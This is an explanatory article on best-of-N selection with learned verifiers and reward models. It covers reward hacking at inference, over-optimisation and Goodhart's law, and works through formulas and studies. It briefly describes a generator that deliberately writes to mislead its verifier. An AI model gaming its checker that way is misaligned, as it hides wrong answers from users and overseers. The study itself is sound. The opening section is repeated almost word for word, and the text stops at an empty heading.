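# Reward hacking and verifier quality when a reward model selects outputs at inference time

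## How does a reward model select an output?

A large language model usually draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random from a range of likely ones, so ten runs on the same question can produce ten different answers, some right and some wrong. Developers therefore have the model answer many times and use a reward model to choose which answer to return. A reward model is a learned model that scores each output to estimate its quality. Because the scores are estimates, a system that always picks the highest-scoring of many answers will sometimes pick one whose score is far too high. This is called reward hacking at inference.

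The basic procedure is called best-of-N. Given a prompt x, a language model called the generator independently samples N candidate answers, y₁ to y_N. A verifier gives each candidate a score r(x, yᵢ), and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. N varies widely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, mostly sampled eight candidates per problem, while Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, sampled 1,860. A candidate can also be a whole recorded run of an AI agent, including its tool calls and the files it changed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes verifiers that turn such a run into a single number for ranking.

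A verifier is any reward model, program or other checker that judges whether an answer or a step is correct, such as a test suite for code. Most questions have no program that can check their answers, so developers train a model to judge them, called a learned verifier. Its score is a proxy for true quality, such as correctness in mathematics or human preference for an essay.

To measure how well a verifier selects, researchers need problems with a reference answer, meaning one known to be correct. Lightman and colleagues took the candidate that the verifier ranked highest for each problem and reported the share of problems on which its final answer matched the reference answer. The verifier had no access to the reference answer, as in ordinary use.

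### Outcome verifiers and step verifiers

An outcome verifier (also called an outcome reward model) gives one score to a whole answer. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from a generator built on GPT-4, labeled each solution right or wrong by checking its final answer, and trained a model to predict the label. They used the prediction at the solution's last token as the score. Such labels are easy to produce, but a "wrong" label doesn't identify the step that failed, and a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled "right".

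A step verifier, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores each reasoning step. *VersaPRM* (2025) formally defines it as a function that takes a solution of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. Its training labels must also apply to individual steps, and developers get them from human readers or automated estimates. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label solutions step by step, and trained on about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions.

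"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared a step verifier with an outcome verifier on 500 competition problems held out from the MATH benchmark. The step verifier picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. It beat the outcome verifier at every number of candidate solutions tested, and the gap widened as that number grew. Because the two verifiers had learned from different data, the paper also reports a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large step verifier supplying the labels in place of people. Step labels gave better results there too, but I would not conclude that they always will.

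## How does a reward model select an output?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a range of likely ones. Ten runs on the same question can therefore produce ten different answers, some right and some wrong. Developers use this variety by having the model answer many times and returning the answer that gets the highest score from a reward model, a second model trained to estimate the quality of an output. Because the scores are estimates, the highest of many will sometimes be far too high.

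The basic procedure is called best-of-N. Given a prompt x, the generator, which is the language model that writes the answers, independently samples N candidates, y₁ to y_N. A verifier computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. N varies widely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, mostly used eight candidates per problem, while Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used 1,860. For an AI agent, a candidate can be a whole recorded run, including tool calls, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes verifiers that turn such a run into a single number for ranking.

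The broader term "verifier" covers any reward model, program or other checker that judges whether an answer or a step is correct, including a test suite for code. Most questions have no program that can check their answers, so developers train a model to judge them, called a learned verifier. Its score is a proxy for true quality, which means correctness in mathematics and might mean human preference for an essay.

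To measure how well a verifier selects, researchers need problems with a reference answer, meaning one known to be correct. Lightman and colleagues reported the share of problems on which the final answer of the verifier's highest-ranked candidate matched the reference answer. The verifier chose without seeing the reference answer, as it would have to in ordinary use.

### Outcome verifiers and step verifiers

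An outcome verifier (also called an outcome reward model) gives one score to a whole answer. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from a generator built on GPT-4, labeled each solution right or wrong by checking its final answer, and trained a model to predict the label. They used the prediction at the solution's last token as the score. Such labels are easy to produce but coarse, because a "wrong" label doesn't show which step failed, and a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled "right".

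A step verifier (a process reward model, or PRM) scores each reasoning step. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a function that maps a solution of k steps to k numbers between 0 and 1. Training it requires labels for individual steps, which developers get from human readers or automated estimates. Lightman and colleagues used human readers and trained on about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions.

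On 500 competition problems held out from the MATH benchmark, their step verifier picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. It beat their outcome verifier for every N they tried, and the gap widened as N grew. Because the two verifiers had different training data, the team also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, which the large step verifier labeled instead of people. Training on step labels gave better results there too. The advantage was less clear when Zhang and colleagues compared two 72-billion-parameter verifiers on eight candidates per problem. The step verifier averaged 69.3% across seven benchmarks and the outcome verifier 68.9%.

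Verifiers also differ in how they arrive at a score. A discriminative verifier reads the candidate once and outputs a number. A generative verifier, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists alongside outcome and step verifiers, writes its judgement as text, often after a critique. The critique can catch more errors, but it takes more computation. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the computation for 32 candidates on a hard mathematics contest. Their small discriminative verifier used about 2% as much computation as generating the candidates, while one pass of a generative verifier used over 50% more than generating them.

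### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, and a step verifier supplies several. Three rules for combining them are common.

- **Product.** Multiply the step scores. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, Lightman and colleagues read the product as the probability that every step is correct.
- **Minimum.** Take the lowest step score, so that a solution is as good as its weakest step.
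- **Last step.** Take the score after the final step and ignore the others, on the assumption that it already reflects everything before it.

The choice of rule can change the winner. Here are three invented candidates for one problem, with the top score under each rule in bold:

| Candidate | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98, 0.70, 0.95 | **0.65** | 0.70 | 0.95 |
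| B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.88, 0.86, 0.87 | 0.50 | **0.85** | 0.87 |
| C | 0.90, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The product rule selects candidate A, which has one doubtful step but only three steps in total. The minimum rule selects candidate B, which has no step below 0.85, although its five step scores multiply to only 0.5. The last-step rule selects candidate C, ignoring an earlier step that the verifier rates as more likely wrong than right.

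How much the rule for combining step scores matters depends on the verifier. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and noted that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. Zhang and colleagues found larger differences, which depended on what the verifier was trained to predict. The product and the minimum worked better for verifiers that predict whether the current step is correct. Other verifiers predict how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from the current step, and for these, using only the last step's score did clearly better. Each of their predictions already accounts for the earlier steps, so multiplying them makes little sense.

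Papers use different rules for combining a verifier's step scores into one score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for verifiers trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those that give unbounded scores. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the last step's score with the product and uses the last step's score, which did slightly better. Another option, in *VersaPRM*, is a plain average. A published best-of-N result for a step verifier therefore depends on both the verifier and the rule.

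### Votes, beams and coverage

Majority vote is the simplest alternative to best-of-N and uses no verifier. It returns the most common final answer among the candidates. This works because independent attempts that go wrong tend to reach different answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most common one. It fails when the generator repeats the same wrong answer more often than it produces the correct one.

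A verifier-weighted vote combines the two ideas by adding up the verifier's scores for all candidates that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total. Suppose candidates A and C above both end with 42 and candidate B ends with 36. Best-of-N with the minimum rule returns 36, because B has the highest score. The weighted vote returns 42, because its total is 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10, against 0.85 for 36. *SCAN* (2025) defines this vote with either the minimum or the last-step score as the weight.

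Picking the answer a learned verifier scores highest does not always beat majority vote. With 32 candidates per problem on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Montgomery and colleagues measured accuracies of 51.9% for a single sample, 60.8% for best-of-N, 66.6% for majority vote and 68.8% for the weighted vote. But Lightman and colleagues found that their step verifier comfortably beat majority vote, and that weighting the votes brought no noticeable improvement. The results most likely differ because Montgomery's team used a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, while Lightman's used a fine-tuned GPT-4.

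Step-level beam search uses the verifier during generation, whereas all of the methods above wait until the candidates are complete. The generator proposes several possible next steps for each partial answer, a step verifier scores the extended versions, and the system keeps only the few with the highest scores. This repeats until the answers are finished. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four each time. A wrong score does more harm here than in best-of-N, because the search never completes a partial answer it has dropped.

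Coverage, often reported as pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. It is the highest accuracy possible for any method that returns one of the candidates. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with eight candidates, coverage averaged 74.7%, while majority vote reached 66.2% and the team's best step verifier reached 69.3%. That verifier closed about a third of the gap between majority vote and coverage, but most of the older step verifiers in the same comparison scored below majority vote. Coverage rises with N, but as *CodeMonkeys* (2025) points out for software repair, the extra correct candidates help only if the selection method can tell them from the incorrect ones.

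### Who selects outputs this way

Several developers have described using this kind of selection. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 samples. The released model did not offer parallel sampling. Later that year, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. It sampled multiple attempts at each task, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%, though the test filter may account for part of that gain. All Hands AI, which builds coding agents, reported a rise from 60.6% to 66.4% on the same benchmark with five attempts, a similar filter and a trained critic. The verifier in *SWE-Master*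 (2026) writes a simulated test report for each coding attempt and predicts a reward from it, repeating the process three times.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes selection further by repeating it in rounds. The system starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 assessments of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average score, rewrites them using the assessments, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 assessments. The same model writes and scores the proofs. Human experts graded the top proofs and judged that they solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

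Some systems sample several outputs in parallel without ranking them. The agent in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) writes four solutions to part of a physics olympiad problem and merges them into a new solution, which may not match any of the four.

### Errors, over-optimisation and reward hacking

A verifier can produce false negatives, which are correct answers or steps that it rejects or scores low, and false positives, which are wrong ones that it accepts or scores highly. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a false positive. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The candidate solution treats only five of the 30 possible exchanges as returning the same colour,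 so its answer is 1/6. But Bob has two balls of that colour after Alice's move, so ten exchanges return it and the correct answer is 1/3. The verifier accepted the mistaken step, which reads smoothly.

Best-of-N is more vulnerable to a verifier overrating a wrong candidate than underrating a correct one. A single wrong candidate becomes the output if it is overrated enough to get the highest score, even when many other candidates are correct. If the verifier underrates one correct candidate, another correct one may still score highest.

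A larger N makes such a candidate more likely to appear. Adding candidates never lowers the highest score in the pool, but it can lower the true quality of the candidate selected. Over-optimisation occurs when more selection raises the verifier's score while true quality falls. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight decline of this kind with their outcome verifier on the easiest problems.

Reward hacking at inference means that the system selects an output because the output exploits an error in the verifier. The term "reward hacking" comes from training, where a model rewarded for high scores can learn to produce whatever scores well. In best-of-N, the generator doesn't learn from the scores, because it never receives them and selection doesn't change its weights. Lightman and colleagues kept their generator fixed, and it would have written the faulty ball-counting solution even without a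 verifier.

Selection can favor wrong answers even if nothing in the process is aimed at fooling the verifier. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred contains an error that makes the verifier score it above every sound solution. A user who takes a single sample will rarely see such a candidate, but a system that draws 300 samples and returns the top-scored one will return one about 95% of the time.

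## Why does picking the highest score favour the verifier's mistakes?

A verifier that judges almost every candidate correctly can still select poorly, because the few wrong candidates it overrates can rank highest. The harm depends on the kind of error and is easiest to calculate for a verifier that only accepts or rejects candidates.

### A verifier that accepts or rejects

Consider a test suite, which a program either passes or fails. The system draws N candidates, returns one of the accepted ones at random, and gives no answer if the verifier rejects them all. On any one problem, three numbers determine how often it returns a correct answer:

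- p, the base accuracy, is the probability that a single candidate is correct.
- t, the true positive rate, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate.
- f, the false positive rate, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate.

A single candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier also accepts some wrong candidates, so its overall acceptance probability is s = a + f(1 − p). It rejects all N independent candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. Otherwise the system returns an accepted candidate, which is correct with probability a/s. The success rate is therefore

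(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Extra candidates make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but they don't change that share.

Suppose p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Then a = 0.18 and s = 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, so the ceiling is 82%. The table compares this verifier with two that never accept a wrong answer, one of which rejects more than half of the correct answers.

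| N | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | t = 0.9, f = 0 | t = 0.45, f = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% | 31% |
| 16 | 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 64 | 82% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Ceiling | 82% | 100% | 100% |

When f is zero, false negatives only add time. With 64 candidates, the verifier that misses 55% of correct answers but accepts no wrong ones does far better than the one that misses 10% and accepts one wrong answer in 20. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove the same asymmetry in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, considering each type of error on its own. When both types occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because it depends on the ratio f/t. With f = 0.05, cutting t from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 82% to 69%.

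The false positives cause a loss of about three percentage points at N = 4 and more than 15 at N = 16. Iyengar proves that the loss is never more than N times f, so when a system is tested with only a few candidates, its verifier can appear to have no false positives.

The ceiling is much lower on hard problems. If p falls to 0.01 and the verifier stays the same, 100 of 10,000 candidates are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 15% of the accepted candidates (90 of 585) are correct. A system that draws 300 candidates has at least one correct candidate in the pool 95% of the time but returns a correct one only 15% of the time. To raise the ceiling to 90%, the false positive rate would have to drop from one in 20 to about one in 1,000.

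A system could also keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes 1/s draws on average, which is between four and five for the easier problem above and 17 for the harder one. The accuracy is then exactly a/s. The gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, no matter how many samples the system draws.

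### Mixed difficulty and repeated checks

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using a benchmark's average solve rate can overestimate the result when the benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Using the measured rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The average can also overestimate the ceiling. With the verifier above, a benchmark split evenly between problems with p = 0.2 and p = 0.01 levels off near 49%, but the formula gives 68% for the average p.

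Mixed difficulty also explains why a small N can be best when wrong answers are penalised. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from false positives. If a correct answer on the half-and-half benchmark earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and no answer scores zero, the average score peaks at seven candidates and eventually turns negative. The verifier accepts an answer early on most of the easier problems, so later candidates mainly add answers to the hard problems, and most of those answers are wrong.

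Stroebl and colleagues also found that the false positive rate on two coding benchmarks correlates strongly with the generator's single-sample accuracy, so a rate measured with one generator may not hold for another, even on the same tests. They conclude that a weak model, resampled without limit, can't match the single-sample accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. For example, a system with a ceiling of 15% can't match a model that is right 20% of the time at the first attempt, however many samples it draws.

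Taking a majority verdict over several runs of the verifier works only if its errors differ from one run to the next. Suppose that 10% of wrong candidates pass 80% of the checks, the other wrong candidates never pass, and correct candidates pass 90% of the time. With p = 0.2, one check gives a ceiling of 74%. A majority of many checks accepts every correct candidate, but also all of the wrong candidates that usually pass, and the ceiling falls to 71%. Iyengar shows that, in general, repeated checks lower the ceiling when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language models acting as judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, but not on the science benchmark GPQA.

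### Rare errors that outscore everything

With an accept-or-reject verifier, the success rate on a problem never falls as N grows. It levels off because a false positive has no advantage over a correct answer once the verifier has accepted both. With ranking, a false positive can score higher than a correct answer and be picked over it, so the success rate can fall as N grows.

Extending the earlier example of an error that outscores every sound solution shows how accuracy changes with N. The numbers are again made up. Of the candidates for a problem, 30% are correct and 0.5% contain a convincing error of this kind. The verifier ranks the other 69.5%, which are also wrong, below every correct answer. Best-of-N succeeds when the pool contains no convincing error and at least one correct answer. The first condition holds with probability 0.995^N. From this, subtract the cases in which all N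 candidates are ordinary wrong answers, which have probability 0.695^N. The accuracy is

0.995^N − 0.695^N.

| N | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 1% |

Up to about 12 candidates, the growing chance of having a correct answer outweighs the risk of a convincing error. After that, a correct answer is almost always present, so each further candidate mostly adds risk. If the verifier accepted both the correct answers and the convincing errors without ranking them, accuracy would level off at 98% (0.300/0.305).

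This verifier would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test, because it ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one 99.3% of the time. Making the convincing errors ten times rarer raises peak accuracy to 99%, but the peak moves only from 12 candidates to 18. The decline comes later, and accuracy is 61% when N reaches 1,000.

### Why the highest score is too high

Few learned verifiers rank so cleanly. A more typical one gives each candidate a score equal to its true quality plus some error, and the errors are as often negative as positive. The winner's score is still too high on average, because picking the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. If 100 candidates have identical quality and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will average about 2.5 above the true quality. With 1,000 candidates of the same quality,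 it will average about 3.2 above.

If quality varies too, a high score reflects some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for independent, normally distributed quality and error. With both averages set at zero, the expected quality of a candidate is its score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

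When true quality and the verifier's error have equal variance, half of the winner's score is, on average, error. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 and has an expected quality of 1.8. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and has an expected quality of 2.3, so true quality rises even though the overstatement also grows.

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it regressional Goodhart and note that every inexact measure is subject to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats this form as the easiest to deal with because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example above, the correction halves every score, which leaves the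 order of the candidates unchanged, so best-of-N returns the same winner with a more accurate estimate of its quality.

### When more candidates lower accuracy

An answer in mathematics is usually right or wrong, so we can ask how likely a candidate is to be correct given its score. Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct, that correct ones score 1 on average and wrong ones 0, and that the verifier's error has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that a high-scoring candidate is correct then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table shows what share of the candidates at each score are correct, for four kinds of error. The Laplace distribution has thicker tails than the normal, and Student's t, here with three degrees of freedom, has thicker tails still. In the last column the errors are normal, but their standard deviation is 1.5 for wrong candidates.

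| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t | Normal, wider for wrong candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 64% | 63% | 45% |
| 2 | 66% | 64% | 73% | 49% |
| 3 | 84% | 64% | 63% | 39% |
| 4 | 93% | 64% | 55% | 20% |
| 6 | 99% | 64% | 46% | 1% |
| Limit | 100% | 64% | 30% | 0% |

If the verifier's errors follow the same normal distribution for correct and wrong candidates, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is correct. To score 4, a correct candidate needs an error of 3 and a wrong one needs an error of 4, which is far rarer. The ratio between these two probabilities grows with the score, so correct candidates dominate the highest scores and accuracy doesn't fall, even though the verifier is noisy.

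With Laplace errors that ratio stays constant, so beyond a certain score a higher one gives no further information. With Student's t the ratio shrinks. An error of 20 is only slightly rarer than an error of 19, so an extreme score indicates an extreme error and is weak evidence of correctness. The share of correct candidates therefore gradually returns to 30%, the same as for a single random sample. In the last column it drops below 30%, because wrong candidates have the wider spread and so supply nearly all of the extreme scores.

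Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these four patterns extend to any quality measure with an upper and a lower limit. They also show how to calculate best-of-N accuracy from the share of correct candidates at each score. Let u be a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the share of correct candidates at that position. Best-of-N accuracy is the average of Q(u) with weights N·u^(N−1). As N grows, more of the weight falls near the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1%.

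Accuracy can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere, and it has no more turning points than Q. A fault in the top 0.5% of the ranking has little effect until N is on the order of 1/0.005, or 200, which is roughly how the convincing errors behaved above. The weights also explain why a verifier's good average performance gives little assurance that accuracy won't fall as N grows. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, accuracy fell with N although the verifier ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

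Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach similar conclusions by comparing the best correct candidate with the best wrong one. For normally distributed scores, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If correct and wrong candidates have the same spread, both maxima rise together and the correct side keeps its lead. If the wrong candidates have the wider spread, their maximum rises faster and catches up at about

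n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

n* is an approximate crossing point, not the exact N with the highest accuracy, and it is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. For the last column of the table, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong candidates were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000, and at 1.1 it would be over 10²¹. A fatter tail in the wrong candidates' scores guarantees that accuracy will eventually fall, but the fall may require far more candidates than anyone will draw.

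Yano and colleagues also distinguish the effect of adding a second candidate from the effect of large N. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when a correct candidate outscores a wrong one more than half the time. At large N, the upper tails of the score distributions determine the outcome. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as N grows, or fall and then rise if the correct candidates score lower on average but have the fatter upper tail.

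### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Theorists had already identified the tail of the error as the deciding factor in Goodhart's law when quality is on a continuous scale. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found normal errors close to harmless. With power-law errors, where large values are much more common, quality first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to its level without selection. They estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 14% (roughly best-of-7) can backfire under power-law errors even when score and quality correlate at 0.99.

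*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy-tailed error as one whose large values become rare more slowly than any exponential. It analyses keeping only outputs that score above a rising threshold, when the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the kept outputs returns to the average for all outputs. If the error is very light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

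Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward avoids the problem in training. Bounding the reward doesn't help best-of-N, because squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged and the same candidate wins.

The independence assumption matters as much as the tail of the error distribution, because verifiers plausibly make larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a thicker tail for worse outputs. Stronger selection then lowers expected quality without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error does, selection keeps improving quality whatever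 the correlation between them. But in an example where low quality tends to go with large, heavy-tailed errors, selection drives quality to its minimum, and surprisingly does so faster when the tail is lighter. A thick tail is therefore a warning sign, but judging the effect of selection also requires knowing which candidates have the large errors.

### Errors outside the familiar range

So far the error has been random noise, but learned verifiers also make systematic mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for selection that pushes into a region where the usual link between measure and goal no longer holds. They say this can happen because a simplified rule fits ordinary cases well but extreme ones badly, or because the underlying relationship itself changes, as when an instrument underreports wind speeds above its design limit.

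Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it past the point where it helps. Best-of-N can reach such cases too, because the winner of 1,000 candidates is a far less typical sample than the winner of four, and the verifier may have seen few examples like it in training. According to *Embedded Agency*, this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be abrupt and may not show up under weaker selection.

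The other two categories in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme are less central to selection. Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Best-of-N only chooses among existing answers, so it does not intervene in this sense. A looser version still applies, because even if informative answers tend to be long, choosing for length will also select long answers that are not informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own ends, such as a generator that deliberately writes to mislead the verifier. Gao and colleagues did not expect this from the models they tested in 2022, and they warned that the patterns they found might no longer hold once models could do it.

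In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normal, independent noise can't produce one. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause a fall, as in the Student's t column above.

### What the tails of real verifiers look like

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. The larger model's results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This evidence is only partly reassuring because it covers all scores pooled together, and a pool can look normal even when most of the top-scoring answers are wrong. Gui and colleagues tried to predict harmful selection from the spread of the top scores alone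 and did worse than chance.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and coding problems. Correct answers had the higher average score, but in many settings wrong answers had the larger variance. This combination makes the accuracy of the top-scoring answer rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Gui and colleagues checked the top-scoring eighth of answers for 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, these answers were at least as good as the average candidate. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

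The two findings are compatible. Gui and colleagues had 32 answers per problem, and by their own theorem, one can't infer anything from 32 answers about selecting among more. A wider spread among wrong answers may lower accuracy only when there are hundreds or thousands of candidates.

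## Does true quality fall as more answers are compared?

True quality can fall as more answers are compared, and researchers have measured this in mathematics, answers to general instructions and programming. Quality began to fall at four candidates in one experiment and at about 400 in another. In a third, the verifier's lead over majority vote was still growing at 1,860 candidates. The result seems to depend heavily on the verifier's size and training data.

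### A decline after 400 candidates

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured one of the earliest curves of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They used GPT-3-generation models, so the exact numbers are dated, but later work still builds on the design.

The team wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters as the generator and trained a second model of the same size as an outcome verifier, using 100 solutions to each training problem. They fine-tuned the generator for only two passes over the training problems. More passes made a single attempt more likely to be correct, but they also made the generator's answers too similar, so fewer problems had at least one correct answer among 100 attempts.

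With 100 candidates per test problem, this pair of small models slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. According to the paper, this happens because a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

Two other details of the experiment fit that explanation. The verifier was trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so a pool of several hundred probably contained kinds of mistakes it had rarely or never seen. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning.

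Cobbe and colleagues also partly remedied this by letting the several highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, instead of returning the top-ranked one. Accuracy was highest with three to five voters when there were 100 candidates, and with about 30 when there were 3,200. A wrong solution with an inflated score can't win the vote unless other highly ranked solutions reach the same wrong answer. The best share of voters fell from 3–5% of the pool to about 1%, so the verifier's ranking still excluded most candidates from the vote.

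### A reward model in place of human judges

GSM8K has reference answers, so a program can count the correct solutions. For most chatbot requests, true quality is a matter of human preference, and collecting enough human judgements to draw a precise curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in their 2022 experiments by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

The researchers defined true quality as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. In each experiment, a generator produced many answers to a prompt, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored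 it.

The paper includes one question as an example: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected as the pool grew:

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
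| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as more answers are compared, but the gold score for a single question goes up and down. Gao and colleagues found a clear trend only when they averaged over many questions, with the gold score rising at first and later falling.

### Measuring how strongly the system selects

N is an awkward measure of selection, because going from one candidate to ten changes the output far more than going from 1,001 to 1,010. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the answers that best-of-N returns with the answers the generator gives when sampled once. For best-of-N it is

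KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. A single sample has a divergence of zero.

The formula follows from the weights in the previous section. The winner's position u in the ranking has density N·u^(N−1), while a single random candidate's position has density 1 between 0 and 1. The divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the winner's position, which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N candidates, log u averages −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

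This calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. If the generator can repeat an answer, the true divergence may be smaller, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a different bound, which depends on how likely the generator is to write the selected output. If the generator writes the answer the verifier scores highest one time in ten, the system returns that answer nearly every time as N grows. The divergence then levels off at log 10, or about 2.3 nats, while the simple formula keeps rising. The difference matters for one-word answers but rarely for long ones, which almost never repeat exactly.

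### The shape of the curve

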